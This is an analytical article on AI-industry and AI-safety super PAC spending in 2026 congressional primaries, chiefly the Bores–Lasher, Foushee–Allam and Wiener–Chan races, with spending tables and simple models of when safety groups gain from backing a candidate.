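### Leading the Future picks its first target

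Bores announced his campaign on October 20, 2025. Four weeks later, Leading the Future named him as its first target and accused him of pushing "ideological and politically motivated legislation," according to Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat in opening shot of midterms* (2025). Common Dreams reported that Bores answered that if the group's backers feared regulators who understood their business, they were "telling on themselves."

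Governor Kathy Hochul signed a modified version of the bill in December. Leading the Future had opposed the original but accepted the new text. It continued to campaign against Bores anyway. Because the bill was already law, defeating him could only discourage other politicians from writing similar bills.

In *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, Neyman explained why Leading the Future didn't need its ads to work. Bores was an underdog who would probably lose anyway, and the network could then take the credit, as Fairshake had with Katie Porter.

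The attacks mostly avoided the RAISE Act. Flyers denounced Bores for having worked at Palantir, although Palantir cofounder Joe Lonsdale is a Leading the Future donor. Bores says he quit over the company's work on immigration enforcement.

The Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group that favors regulating the industry, said on the day of the announcement that the attacks would strengthen Bores' reputation as an AI safety champion. The attacks did bring him publicity. Bores hadn't planned to make AI the center of his campaign, but national outlets wanted to know why AI billionaires were trying to stop a state legislator, and he started talking about AI constantly.

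### The response, and the result

Four super PACs advertised for Bores. The largest spender was Jobs and Democracy PAC, Public First's Democratic arm. You Can Push Back belonged to Chris Larsen, the crypto billionaire and Anthropic investor, who said he got involved because the industry was threatening to make examples of candidates. Dream NYC started with a large donation from one Anthropic employee. Guardrails Alliance, which unions and tech workers had just formed, joined in the final week.

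In March both networks gave Transformer their private polls. According to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*, Public First's poll had Bores narrowly ahead with 20%, while Leading the Future's had Lasher at 6% and Bores at 11%, far behind Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy. Campaigns choose which polls to release, so neither is good evidence. By May 21 an Emerson College poll had Bores and Lasher nearly tied.

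*The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, a tracker of federal filings, logged the two networks' spending as it came in. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026) gives these running totals:

| Date | Jobs and Democracy PAC, for Bores | Leading the Future's Think Big, against Bores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 4 | $1.9 million | $2.6 million |
| June 1 | $3.0 million | $4.1 million |
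| June 5 | $3.5 million | $6.3 million |
| June 13 | $5.7 million | $6.8 million |
| June 17 | $6.9 million | $7.8 million |
| June 22 | $10.8 million | $8.1 million |

Public First's arm was behind until the final week, and it spent more than 70% of its total through June 22 in June itself. If the aim was to elect Bores, the money came late, because voters had already seen months of ads and coverage. The timing matters less if the aim was to show other politicians that the network would defend its allies.

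Lasher had 39% and Bores 35% with 85% of the vote counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). Schlossberg had 10.8% and the anti-Trump lawyer George Conway had 6.1%. If one voter in 50 had switched from Lasher to Bores, they would have tied. The only more expensive House primary was the Massie race in Kentucky.

Many things besides AI could explain a four-point gap. Lasher had the support of Nadler, Hochul and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that AI ranked 29th among 39 issues in a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people. Opponents also attacked Bores over the support he received. Schlossberg told him in a debate that he was in the middle of "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic," and Leading the Future called him the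 only candidate who was bought and paid for.

### Who spent how much

News reports differed, putting the money for Bores at $18 million to $19 million and Public First's part of it at $12 million or $13 million. The best current figures come from Transformer's tracker, which updates from Federal Election Commission (FEC) filings every six hours and replaces old filings when a committee amends them. On December 1, Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) listed $15.03 million for Bores, and Transformer's *Think Big* (2026) listed $8.16 million against him.

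| Spender | Aim | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC (Public First) | For Bores | $15.0 million |
| You Can Push Back (Larsen) | For Bores | At least $2.0 million |
| Dream NYC | For Bores | At least $1.7 million |
| Guardrails Alliance | For Bores | $0.3 million |
| Think Big (Leading the Future) | Against Bores | $8.2 million |
| Bloomberg-backed super PAC | For Lasher | About $10 million |

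The figures for the smaller committees are minimums because they come from partial records. Transformer's *NY House District 12 Primary* put You Can Push Back's spending at $1.9 million in early June, and Citation Needed's *Recent expenditures* lists two more payments by that group, as well as Guardrails Alliance's payments. The Dream NYC figure is the running total in its own filing, which covers spending through June 8 (Dream NYC, 2026). Together the four groups spent at least $19.0 million.

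Much of the disagreement between the figures comes from their dates. Jobs and Democracy PAC's total was $10.8 million the day before the primary. On election night, NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* put Public First's spending at roughly $13 million, and Politico said about $12 million later that week. Some reports also count only Public First's money, while others add the three smaller groups. The June 22 tracker's $18.9 million combines the money for and against Bores.

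Late filings may not explain the whole gap between $13 million and $15 million. The Intercept's analysis after the primaries put the two networks' spending in the district at $21.3 million, which leaves about $13 million for Public First. Citation Needed lists a digital ad payment of $294,142 six times in three days. These could be equal parts of a larger order, or the same order reported more than once. The higher figure is possible, since the PAC reported spending $20.07 million in total through September. Public First probably spent $15 million in the district, but it may have spent $13 million.

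The AI totals leave out Bloomberg's money because, as Transformer's *About This Tracker* explains, the tracker follows only committees with known ties to the AI industry. These totals make the race look lopsided, with $19 million for Bores against $8 million. Adding Bloomberg's $10 million brings the outside money against Bores or for his main rival to about $18 million, so Public First and its allies roughly matched their opponents' money.

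### How each side judged the result

Carson called the loss "a tactical defeat" for his network but a "strategic victory" for AI safety advocates, because it had shown how much money they could raise. He also said that pressure from his super PACs had led OpenAI to distance itself from Leading the Future. That claim is unproven, because OpenAI declined to comment on the network and its support for regulation was growing for other reasons too.

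Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI regulation, told Politico that Leading the Future had entered the race as "a genuinely frightening force," but that politicians didn't seem to fear it by the end. Because the network never celebrated, he thought it knew that it hadn't caused the loss. In response to the result, Leading the Future cofounder Josh Vlasto promised to support candidates who favor national rules "with strong and smart guardrails," according to Axios.

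Adam Kovacevich, who runs the tech industry group Chamber of Progress, thought the advocates were making excuses. "You only need to spin when you don't succeed," he said. He told Rogelberg that Public First had wanted to be able to say it had elected a vocal champion of AI regulation, but it can't. He also said it was too early to judge either side's strategy a complete success or failure.

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House who was about to join OpenAI, wrote that it wasn't "crazy to argue" that the industry network Leading the Future should have backed Bores. He suggested that Lasher could do the industry more harm because he supports the data center moratorium. On Ball's reading, the network spent $8 million to help elect the candidate it had more reason to oppose. But if it wanted to punish Bores for writing a bill, it would have cared less about who won the seat.

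Carson and Calvin had reason to make a defeat sound like a success, and Kovacevich had reason to make it sound worse than it was. Leading the Future's later actions are better evidence than any of their accounts.

### Did the threat frighten other politicians?

Before the primary there were some signs that it did. Neyman had heard that advisers were warning members of Congress against taking pro-safety positions. Leading the Future's choice of target also suggested that legislators risked attack for writing an AI bill but not for cosponsoring one. The group spent nothing against Lasher, who had cosponsored the same law and wanted to stop the data center construction that the industry badly wants.

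After the primary, someone familiar with the network's strategy told Politico that it was unlikely to run another negative campaign like this one. By December 1 Think Big had spent money on 17 Democrats, supporting 16 and opposing only Bores. Carson had said he would welcome another fight and suggested Colorado, where Manny Rutinel was running for Congress on a pro-regulation platform. Think Big's list shows no spending on Rutinel.

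The network's lead committee still had $31.5 million at the end of June, enough for three more campaigns like the one against Bores, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). In November 2025 the network had promised to oppose politicians like Bores across the country, so its restraint is the best evidence for Calvin's view. The backlash had made further attacks less attractive, since each dollar spent against Bores drew more than two dollars in his support.

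The restraint could have other causes. Leading the Future may have decided that one example was enough. The public was turning against AI, and the White House was becoming more interested in regulating the most advanced models, so attacking a supporter of regulation was riskier by summer than it had been in November. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who had defied the White House over his AI transparency bill, won his state Senate race on the same day that Bores lost, Axios reported. His win suggests that a politician can survive such a fight, but he had taken his position long before Bores's result was known. Nobody has counted how many legislators dropped an AI bill after November 2025 or took one up after June 2026.

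### Did the groups burn a bridge?

AI safety supporters argued about this online after the primary. One had just learned that Lasher cosponsored the RAISE Act and wondered whether the movement had needlessly alienated him. Lasher had been friendly to the cause, and now he would remember who had made him work so hard in a tight race.

Another supporter replied that you can learn little about a politician from cosponsorship, whereas Bores had helped write the bill and push it through the legislature. The supporter thought that AI safety advocates had raised Bores' chance of winning from 5% to 30%, and that this benefit was more than 100 times as large as the harm to relations with Lasher, who was unlikely to lead on the issue anyway.

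The formula given earlier can test that claim, with d as how much more Bores is worth than Lasher and r as the access the groups lose if Lasher wins. With D = 0.25 and q = 0.7, the gain is 0.25×d and the loss is 0.7×r, so the gain exceeds the loss if d is more than 2.8 times r. For the gain to be 100 times the loss, d has to be 280 times r.

In the earlier lobbying example, the champion put 30 saved hours back into the issue and the lukewarm friend put in 3, so d is 27. r depends on what Lasher's office would have done and how likely he is to shut the groups out.

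| Hours Lasher's office would put in | Chance that he shuts the groups out | d | r | d divided by r |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 100% | 27 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 10% | 27 | 0.3 | 90 |
| 3 | 3% | 27 | 0.09 | 300 |
| 10 | 25% | 20 | 2.5 | 8 |
| 10 | 100% | 20 | 10 | 2 |

The claim of 100 to 1 holds only if Lasher is lukewarm about AI and almost certain to forgive the groups that backed his opponent. The first assumption is doubtful because he had written several AI bills. The second is too optimistic because his opponent had just received $19 million in outside help.

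These hours exclude the champion's own work, such as drafting bills and persuading colleagues. Counting it would increase d. Neyman expected Bores to influence House Democrats' AI priorities even in his first term. If the champion's work triples d, the ratio is 270 for a lukewarm Lasher with a 10% chance of holding a grudge, which is close to what the claim requires. But a freshman's influence is hard to predict, and Carson's "We win either way" suggests a much smaller d.

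A weaker claim would have been enough for the reply. The gain exceeds the loss in every row except the last, where Lasher cares a good deal about AI and is certain to shut the groups out. If the groups did raise Bores' chance by 25 points, they were probably right to help him.

### How much of Bores' rise came from being attacked?

The 25 points are the weaker part of the argument. The 5% may have come from Bores's polling, which Calvin said was in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. But a candidate polling at 8% in a crowded field eight months before the vote can easily have a better than 5% chance of winning. Neyman gave Bores a 20% chance in October 2025 and 30% in April 2026.

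Neyman also thought the attacks had raised Bores' chances by bringing him favorable coverage, which the safety groups can't take credit for. By the time he wrote, Jobs and Democracy PAC had spent little more than $1 million in support of Bores, and Leading the Future had spent about $2.5 million against him. The Democratic strategist Liz Smith said in *Why corporate AI super PACs spent $27 million on a local election* (Nguyen, 2026) that Bores wasn't "exactly a well-known quantity" before the AI companies went after him.

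| Rise that the safety groups caused | Smallest ratio of d to r that breaks even | Ratio needed for a gain 100 times the loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 points | 2.8 | 280 |
| 10 points | 7 | 700 |
| 5 points | 14 | 1,400 |

If the groups added 10 points, helping Bores made sense only if he was worth at least seven times as much as the access at risk. If they added 5, he had to be worth at least 14 times as much, and the groups had to be confident that Lasher wouldn't hold a grudge.

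But the early and late attacks probably had different effects. Being named as a target made Bores famous, at almost no cost to the network. More than half of the money against him came shortly before June 1 or later, when most interested voters already knew who he was and a flyer about Palantir could only hurt him. Without the ads supporting him, he could have lost the support he had gained. Nobody measured whether the ads prevented this, so the groups' effect could be larger than the change in his odds suggests.

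Individuals also helped Bores. By early June, Transformer had recorded 56 contributions to his campaign from Anthropic employees, worth $186,000, and 21 from employees of OpenAI, whose president was funding the attacks. Neyman thought donations in October helped much more than donations in April, because early fundraising showed the campaign was serious. Individual donors also don't have to ask Lasher for meetings afterward, so their support did less damage to relations with him.

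### The case for defending a champion under attack

Because the difference between the candidates was modest and the groups' effect on the result uncertain, the best argument for backing Bores is its effect on other legislators. A legislator in another state who is considering an AI bill can judge from what happened to Bores who would help if the industry attacked.

Suppose that writing the bill is worth 3 units to a legislator but brings a one-in-three chance of an attack that would do 10 units of harm. The expected harm is about 3.3, so the legislator doesn't write it. If the legislator expects safety groups to offset half the damage, the expected harm falls to about 1.7 and the bill is worth writing. Legislators will expect that help only if the groups also defend champions who might lose.

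Defending Bores could also discourage Leading the Future, whose plan depended on defeating an underdog with little effort. Bores argued in The Nation that his victory would show other leaders that a candidate can withstand the industry's spending. His defeat couldn't show that, but a four-point loss after months of attacks also wasn't the cheap and obvious victory Leading the Future needed. The network weakened the example further by not claiming credit afterward.

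Critics can fairly answer that most politicians don't study spending reports, but do know that Bores wrote the law, that the industry attacked him, and that he isn't going to Congress. A legislator deciding whether to take the same risk is better off with allies who spend $19 million and lose than with no allies, but that support does not protect against defeat.

Supporting Bores was also expensive, taking 81% of what Jobs and Democracy PAC spent on the 2026 elections. The PAC's next-largest effort, for Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, cost $1.62 million. Matching Leading the Future's $8 million would probably have kept the promise just as visibly and left about $7 million for other races. The extra money made more sense as an attempt to win, but much of it arrived in the last ten days, when it could have the least effect.

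The network limited the damage. According to its filings, it spent $15.03 million supporting Bores and nothing opposing Lasher, whom Carson had publicly praised before the vote. Other cosponsors could see that Public First had preferred the bill's author without treating a cosponsor as an enemy. But it couldn't control its allies. Nguyen reported that Politico had found evidence linking You Can Push Back to at least eight new social media accounts that posted pro-Bores content. Larsen's group declined to comment. Schlossberg had already complained of a fake online campaign.

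### What Lasher has said since

Lasher was irritated about the AI money before he won. When someone asked him about AI at the fundraiser that Dollars & Sense describes, he replied with some anger that he was the candidate who had voted consistently for regulation and had no support from the big AI companies.

In his victory speech on June 23, he talked about protecting children, jobs and the environment, and told the "two big AI companies" that had taken an interest in the race, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." Calling them companies wasn't quite accurate, since OpenAI's president had funded Leading the Future but OpenAI had not, and Public First had other donors besides Anthropic. But he lumped the group that shared his position on the RAISE Act together with the group that had fought it, which is some evidence that backing his opponent damaged the first group's relationship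 with him.

According to Rogelberg, he also pledged to pursue the same AI regulation agenda as Bores. He can refuse to take cues from a company and still meet with AI safety advocates, many of whom had no part in the campaign. He has no political reason to abandon a law he cosponsored, even though he now has one to keep his distance from Anthropic's money.

There has been no public sign since then that he has worked with Public First or shut it out. The new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027, so he hasn't yet been able to sponsor or vote on a federal bill. If he introduces a national version of the RAISE Act, the groups will have lost very little. If he works on data centers and hiring instead, it will be hard to tell whether he holds a grudge, because he cared about those AI issues before anyone spent money on Bores.

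## Who counts as an ally when candidates want different kinds of AI regulation?

Bores and Lasher had at least sponsored the same AI law. In North Carolina's 4th district, which includes Durham and Chapel Hill, the two main candidates in the Democratic primary of March 3, 2026 wanted different limits on AI. Representative Valerie Foushee was one of three co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI and the economy. Nida Allam, a Durham County commissioner, supported Senator Bernie Sanders' proposal for a moratorium on new data centers. Public First's Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy PAC, spent about $1.6 million supporting Foushee, who won by roughly 1,200 votes, or one percentage point. "The AI lobby just bought its first seat in Congress," Allam said, according to NOTUS's *Rep. Valerie Foushee Defeats a Primary Challenge From the Left*.

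A couple of weeks before the vote, Dayen (2026), the executive editor of The American Prospect, counted about $1.1 million in outside spending for Allam and $100,000 for Foushee. Allam's money came mostly from progressive groups and from American Priorities, a new PAC formed to counter pro-Israel spending. Jobs and Democracy PAC began advertising about ten days before the primary, and Article One, a PAC with no known tie to AI, added $600,000 for Foushee. Foushee's own campaign had raised just over $550,000 by mid-February.

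### Why Public First backed Foushee, and what critics objected to

Foushee's position as a co-chair of the commission was probably the main reason for backing her. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, had appointed her in December, and Jobs and Democracy PAC also bought about $300,000 of ads for another co-chair, Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey. If Democrats won the House, the commission's leaders could expect a say in the party's AI bills. Foushee was also a sitting member with no record of opposing AI rules, so a rule of backing friendly incumbents, like the NRA's, would have protected her, although the network didn't apply one in Texas.

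She was not a champion, though. By February she had released a report on AI and jobs that asked industry leaders for "clarity" and had held a roundtable in the district. The case for her depended on what she might do with the position.

Critics objected to who was paying. In a later article, Dayen pointed out that two of the three people leading the House Democrats' work on AI were benefiting from ads partly funded by a leading AI company, which he called at least "the suggestion of a conflict of interest." Public First usually answers that it supports candidates who want to regulate companies like Anthropic. That answer is more convincing when the candidate has already proposed rules the company would have to follow, which Foushee hadn't done.

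A local dispute over a data center made the AI money more awkward. A developer wanted to build the center near the town of Apex, and it would use about 300 megawatts, three times as much power as the surrounding communities, according to a retired environmental scientist who lives nearby. About 250 voters signed an open letter asking the candidates to oppose the project and to refuse money from AI executives and companies. Allam agreed to both. Foushee didn't support the project but said local leaders should decide. When a high school student asked her to refuse AI money, she said, "I haven't pledged anything."

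The United States attacked Iran a few days before the primary. The military reportedly used Anthropic's model, Claude, in the strikes, and Allam's last ad attacked Foushee for accepting help from Anthropic. The company had recently objected to another military use of its technology, in the capture of Venezuela's president, but a short ad had little room to explain that.

### What the money gained and what it cost

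If about 600 people had voted for Allam instead of Foushee, the race would have been tied. That is half a percent of the vote, which an ordinary ad campaign can shift, so this may be one of the few races in which Public First's money changed who won.

The money also gave Allam something to campaign against. Foushee did far better among early and mail voters, while Allam surged among people who voted in person in Wake County, the site of the proposed data center, according to The Intercept's *Nida Allam Concedes to Valerie Foushee With Razor-Thin Loss for Progressives* (2026). We'd expect this pattern if the backlash was stronger than the ads. But the Iran strikes also came late in the race, and people who vote on election day may differ from those who vote early, so nobody can say which way the spending moved the result overall.

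Foushee had reason to be grateful to Public First after she won. Her victory statement listed regulating AI second among seven priorities, after stopping President Trump's attacks on democracy. Allam said her own campaign had "pushed our incumbent" toward bolder positions, and she may be right, because a member who nearly loses usually tries to please the people who nearly beat her. Foushee therefore had two reasons to act on AI, gratitude to Public First and pressure from Allam's supporters, and the pressure would have existed even if Public First had stayed out.

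The risk was also large. Before the vote, a careful forecaster would have treated the race as close to even. If Allam had won, she would have entered Congress with good reason to distrust the lobbyists of an AI safety group that had spent money to help her opponent. The network took this risk for an incumbent with a thin record on its issue.

Chris Cooper, a North Carolina political scientist, told NOTUS that AI money was unlikely to become as toxic among Democrats as money from AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby. The comparison was relevant to Foushee, who had taken AIPAC's help in 2022 and sworn it off by 2025, after angry questions at a town hall.

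### Sam Bankman-Fried's candidates in 2022

Foushee and Allam had first run against each other in 2022, when the seat was open. AIPAC's super PAC spent $2.1 million to help Foushee, and Protect Our Future, a super PAC funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the crypto exchange FTX, spent a little over $1 million on her behalf. The two groups accounted for about 90% of the super PAC money in the race. Foushee won by about 47% to 37%. The state party's progressive caucus removed her because of AIPAC's support.

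Protect Our Future described its cause as preventing pandemics, and some of the people it drew on also worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Its largest effort was in Oregon's new 6th district, where it spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, who had researched AI policy and pandemic preparedness but had never held office. House Majority PAC, the main super PAC of the House Democratic leadership, added about $1 million. Flynn's rivals jointly condemned that decision, and the campaign arm of the Congressional Hispanic Caucus, which supported the state legislator Andrea Salinas, also objected. Salinas won with about twice as many votes as Flynn.

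The PAC spent about ten times as much on Flynn as on Foushee, but the difference between the two candidates probably explains more than the difference in money. Foushee was already a leading contender and had been a county commissioner and state legislator, so the ads told voters more about someone many of them knew. Most Oregon voters learned of Flynn from the ads, and then from news stories about who had paid for them. A group can make an unknown candidate viable, but when it spends this much to do so, the source of the money can become the best-known thing about the candidate.

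The 2022 money also had a drawback that nobody could have foreseen. FTX collapsed that November and Bankman-Fried went to prison. Four years later, the voters who signed the open letter about data centers cited his support for Foushee as a reason to reject AI money. Candidates remain associated with their donors whatever the donors do later, so a careful candidate may hesitate to welcome a group that depends on one company.

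### Scott Wiener and Connie Chan

Public First had a much easier choice in San Francisco, where Nancy Pelosi was retiring from California's 11th district. Two Democrats advanced from the top-two primary in June. Scott Wiener, a state senator, won 41% of the vote, and Connie Chan, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, won 29.8% (The Real Deal, 2026). They faced each other again in November.

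Wiener had written SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them before release and accept liability for harms. The governor vetoed it in 2024. A year later Wiener passed SB 53, a narrower law that makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. *Scott Wiener's Tech Platform* (2026), published by his congressional campaign, goes well beyond SB 53. It proposes a federal AI regulator, minimum safety standards that independent experts would check, steep fines, and court orders to halt development at companies that repeatedly and willfully break the rules.

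Chan agreed that AI companies shouldn't regulate themselves, but she had little record of her own on AI. When Wiener pointed this out in a debate, Chan cited a 2024 city law that banned landlords from using software to set rents. Her former boss, Aaron Peskin, had written it, and the city hadn't enforced it against anyone by August 2026, according to CalMatters' *Two progressives, one congressional seat* (2026). Wiener said it was easy for someone who had never worked on AI safety legislation to "armchair quarterback."

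| | Wiener | Chan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Record on AI | Wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 | Cited a city ban on rent-setting software |
| Should AI companies regulate themselves? | No | No |
| Well-known supporters | Public First | Nancy Pelosi, Ro Khanna |
| Total spending behind the candidate | At least $18 million | About $5 million |

The spending totals come from Zhou and Gilman (2026), in *Scott Wiener's experience, money, head start put Connie Chan in a hole*. In October, three weeks before the election, Public First gave $3 million to a super PAC supporting Wiener. Zhou (2026) wrote in *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift* that the gift alone may have exceeded everything Chan's campaign had raised.

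The endorsements didn't follow the candidates' records on AI. Representative Ro Khanna had proposed a federal AI regulator, and Wiener cites Khanna's bill as a model, but Khanna endorsed Chan. According to 48 Hills, a progressive news site in the city, he praised her at an event where he also promoted a tax on billionaires, and Chan supported California's version of that tax while Wiener opposed it. LAist identified housing as the main division between the candidates. Khanna agreed with Wiener about AI but preferred Chan because he also cared about other issues, as most politicians and voters do.

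AI became a central issue in the race almost by accident, after Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon publicly accused AI companies on September 8 of "gambling with our lives." Canvassers who had been getting general questions about AI suddenly had to study the subject (Pho (2026), in *Scott Wiener and Connie Chan both want to rein in AI*). Chan then used Public First's support for Wiener against him, asking at an October debate how voters could trust him to "regulate AI with integrity, and not just placate the industry" (Zhou (2026), in *Scott Wiener, Connie Chan spar over AI at debate*).

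Wiener answers this criticism by saying he earned the support with his record, since no American lawmaker had gotten AI rules passed before he did, according to Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026). He could point to two bills, while Foushee had only a promise to offer. Chan conceded on November 4 (Torrez and Seldon, *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*, 2026). We can't infer from the result that voters accepted his answer about the money, because he also had more experience, a head start and more than three times as much spending behind him.

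Since winning, Wiener has acted as a champion would. He wants a seat on a select committee on AI if Democrats create one, and he supports required testing, audits and a kill switch, Newsroom America reported. A month after the election, he called for "very strong action" from the new Congress (Lotz 2026, *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress*).

Suppose, as in the earlier sections, that a group's ads persuade 2% of voters to switch and that lost access is worth 2. In an even race like Foushee's, the group breaks even if its candidate is worth a little over 4 more than the rival. If its candidate starts 10 points ahead, as Wiener roughly did after the June primary, a difference of 2 is enough, because the group is much less likely to face an offended winner. Wiener's advantage over Chan on AI safety was also far clearer than Foushee's over Allam, so Public First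 took the larger risk in Foushee's race, where the candidates differed less.

### Anthropic's donations

Anthropic announced its first gift to Public First Action, $20 million, in February 2026. The company said that few organized efforts existed to mobilize people who understood what was at stake, while "vast resources" had gone to groups on the other side (Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026)). In April, Anthropic was still the only donor the nonprofit had disclosed, which is one reason reporters and rival candidates often describe the whole network as Anthropic's.

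The network's funding sources have since become more varied. It raised $20 million in the ten days up to June 30, a period that included the New York primary, and its organizers credited a backlash against the industry's super PACs (Axios). Anthropic had made no second gift by then. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that the company's total had reached $40 million by mid-August. If Anthropic's second $20 million came on top of the $80 million that Public First had already raised, the company had supplied at most two-fifths of the money.

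A donor can forbid a nonprofit to spend a gift on elections. If Anthropic attached that condition to either half of its $40 million, the effect on campaigns was probably small. Other donors had given the nonprofit about $60 million by the end of June, and it passed roughly $24 million to its super PACs through September, so it could have covered those transfers without Anthropic's money. A gift reserved for lobbying also frees other donors' money for ads. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money directly to the Public First super PAC, which can spend it for or against candidates (Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026)).

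Critics of money in politics care little about these distinctions. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts Anthropic, OpenAI, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz as one small group, "Big AI," that has given more than $180 million to elect candidates who will advance its preferred policies. Grouping them together obscures that these donors paid for ads against each other. But the report is right that a company with billions at stake in AI rules is helping to choose the people who will write them, however good its motives.

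One way to test the suspicion that Anthropic is trying to buy gentle treatment is to compare what the company would want with what its candidates propose. Fortune reports that Anthropic gave SB 1047 only tentative support in 2024, and only after Wiener had amended it. Wiener's 2026 platform includes fines and court orders that could stop Anthropic's work. A company trying to buy gentle treatment could have found a more convenient candidate, so Wiener's case is fairly good evidence against the charge. The test doesn't settle Foushee's case, because she had proposed nothing specific enough to compare.

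### Regulate AI, or fight the companies?

The groups that want tougher AI rules disagree about what the problem is. Gage divides those with money to spend on politics into two factions. The AI safety faction, which includes Public First, thinks advanced AI could be catastrophic and wants binding rules that both parties support. The faction she calls AI populists, which includes Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, thinks the problem is who controls AI. It wants to make the industry's money a political liability and to make Democrats the party that stands up to the industry.

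Guardrails Alliance's backers include current and former OpenAI employees, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and unions of teachers and professors. Cofounder Shaunna Thomas said the people who build AI want guardrails while those "who profit from it want immunity." Anthropic's leaders both build AI and profit from it, so they don't fit neatly into either group. In New York, Guardrails Alliance still spent its $285,000 on the same candidate as Public First.

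Progressive groups such as Justice Democrats, which backed Allam, define allies more narrowly. Before the North Carolina primary, Justice Democrats spokesman Usamah Andrabi said that spending by any AI super PAC would show voters that Foushee was closer to "Big Tech billionaires" than to her constituents. A group with that view treats Public First's spending as evidence against a candidate, whatever the candidate says about regulation.

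Working with Republicans causes more trouble. In July, Public First Action announced $15 million to help a dozen Republican members of Congress, and its Republican arm also backed Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. Its leaders argue, with good reason, that AI legislation in a divided government needs votes from both parties and that the law may have to survive several changes of control. The populists reply, as Sierra Club members did about Lincoln Chafee, that every Republican who wins helps the party's leaders decide which bills come to a vote. All six of Tomorrow Together's targets were Republicans. Neither populist group targeted any of the five general-election Republicans that Gage lists as Public First's candidates, so the two factions did not fund opposite sides of the same race, at least among those she names.

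The industry's network and its opponents sometimes backed the same politician. In Florida, Leading the Future pledged $5 million for Representative Byron Donalds' campaign for governor, and Public First also ran ads for him, citing his apparent opposition to federal limits on state AI laws. Leading the Future later spent $200,000 on Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas, a cosponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. Either some politicians have persuaded both sides that they are allies, or the networks cared more about buying access to likely winners than about the candidates' positions.

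### Which policy decides who is sympathetic?

"Pro-regulation" covers several policies that attract different politicians. A group has to decide which one it cares about most before it can say whether a candidate is sympathetic, and that decision changes its choice in two of the three races:

| The group's main concern | North Carolina's 4th | New York's 12th | California's 11th |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
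| Catastrophic risk | Open to argument | Bores | Wiener |
| Jobs | Little difference on the record | Lasher | Wiener has the more detailed plan |
| Stopping data centers | Allam | Lasher | Not Wiener |

Wiener's platform covers jobs at some length and includes expanded unemployment benefits and taxes on companies that make large profits from AI. He would make companies pay for their data centers' power and grid costs, but he would speed up approvals for centers that run on clean energy. A group that wants a moratorium on data centers would count the faster approvals as opposition.

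Candidates disagree least about children's safety, and the issue attracts politicians who may have no opinion about catastrophic risk. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. Wiener's platform would ban infinite scroll and auto-play aimed at children, but it lists these bans under social media, not AI. A group that counted everyone who supports protecting children as an ally would have allies in nearly every race but would learn little about how they'd vote on rules for advanced models.

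The first row for North Carolina is the hardest to fill in. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the moratorium as a bill three weeks after the primary. It would stop the construction of new data centers until Congress passes a law protecting the public from AI's dangers (U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*). Sanders presented it as a pause "to ensure the safety of humanity" (Sen. Bernie Sanders's office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast could see Allam as the stronger ally, because with fewer data centers, companies would have less computing power to train new models and would want Congress to pass safety rules quickly so they could build again.

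Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, a Democrat, called a moratorium on AI data centers "idiocy" because China would move ahead (Axios' *Sen. Warner calls AI data center moratorium championed by AOC "idiocy"* (2026)). Safety advocates can add that companies may build abroad instead. Candidates may also support a moratorium for reasons other than safety. At her press conference in Apex, Allam talked mostly about electricity bills, which she called "an AI tax on our power." A member who supports a moratorium for that reason might drop it in return for cheaper electricity and never ask for a safety rule.

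But safety groups have political reasons to take moratorium supporters seriously. In November, voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in 10 states, by Gage's count. No other AI policy has shown that kind of support at the polls. A safety group that spends money to defeat candidates who oppose data centers is likely to lose the trust of the best-organized people on its side of the debate, some of whom will be in Congress after the next election.

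## What can a group do besides backing one candidate or staying silent?

A safety group that wants to work with both Foushee's supporters and Allam's has several options between endorsing one candidate and staying silent. Most of them either make both candidates friendlier to the group or limit how much access it loses if the candidate it didn't choose wins.

### Questionnaires and pledges

In February 2026, Public First Action asked candidates for the House, the Senate, governor and attorney general to state their positions on AI. The topics included transparency, children's safety, jobs, national security, whistleblowers and the division of power between Washington and the states, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate*. The group also wanted to make AI a standard campaign topic.

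A pledge goes further because candidates promise something in public. It can make both candidates friendlier before the group commits to either. Suppose the group announces that it will back a candidate who signs against one who refuses, and stay neutral if both sign or both refuse. Signing costs a candidate 1, because it annoys some donors. The group's help is worth 4 to whoever gets it and costs the rival 4. A candidate then faces these results:

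| | Rival signs | Rival refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Candidate signs | −1 | +3 |
| Candidate refuses | −4 | 0 |

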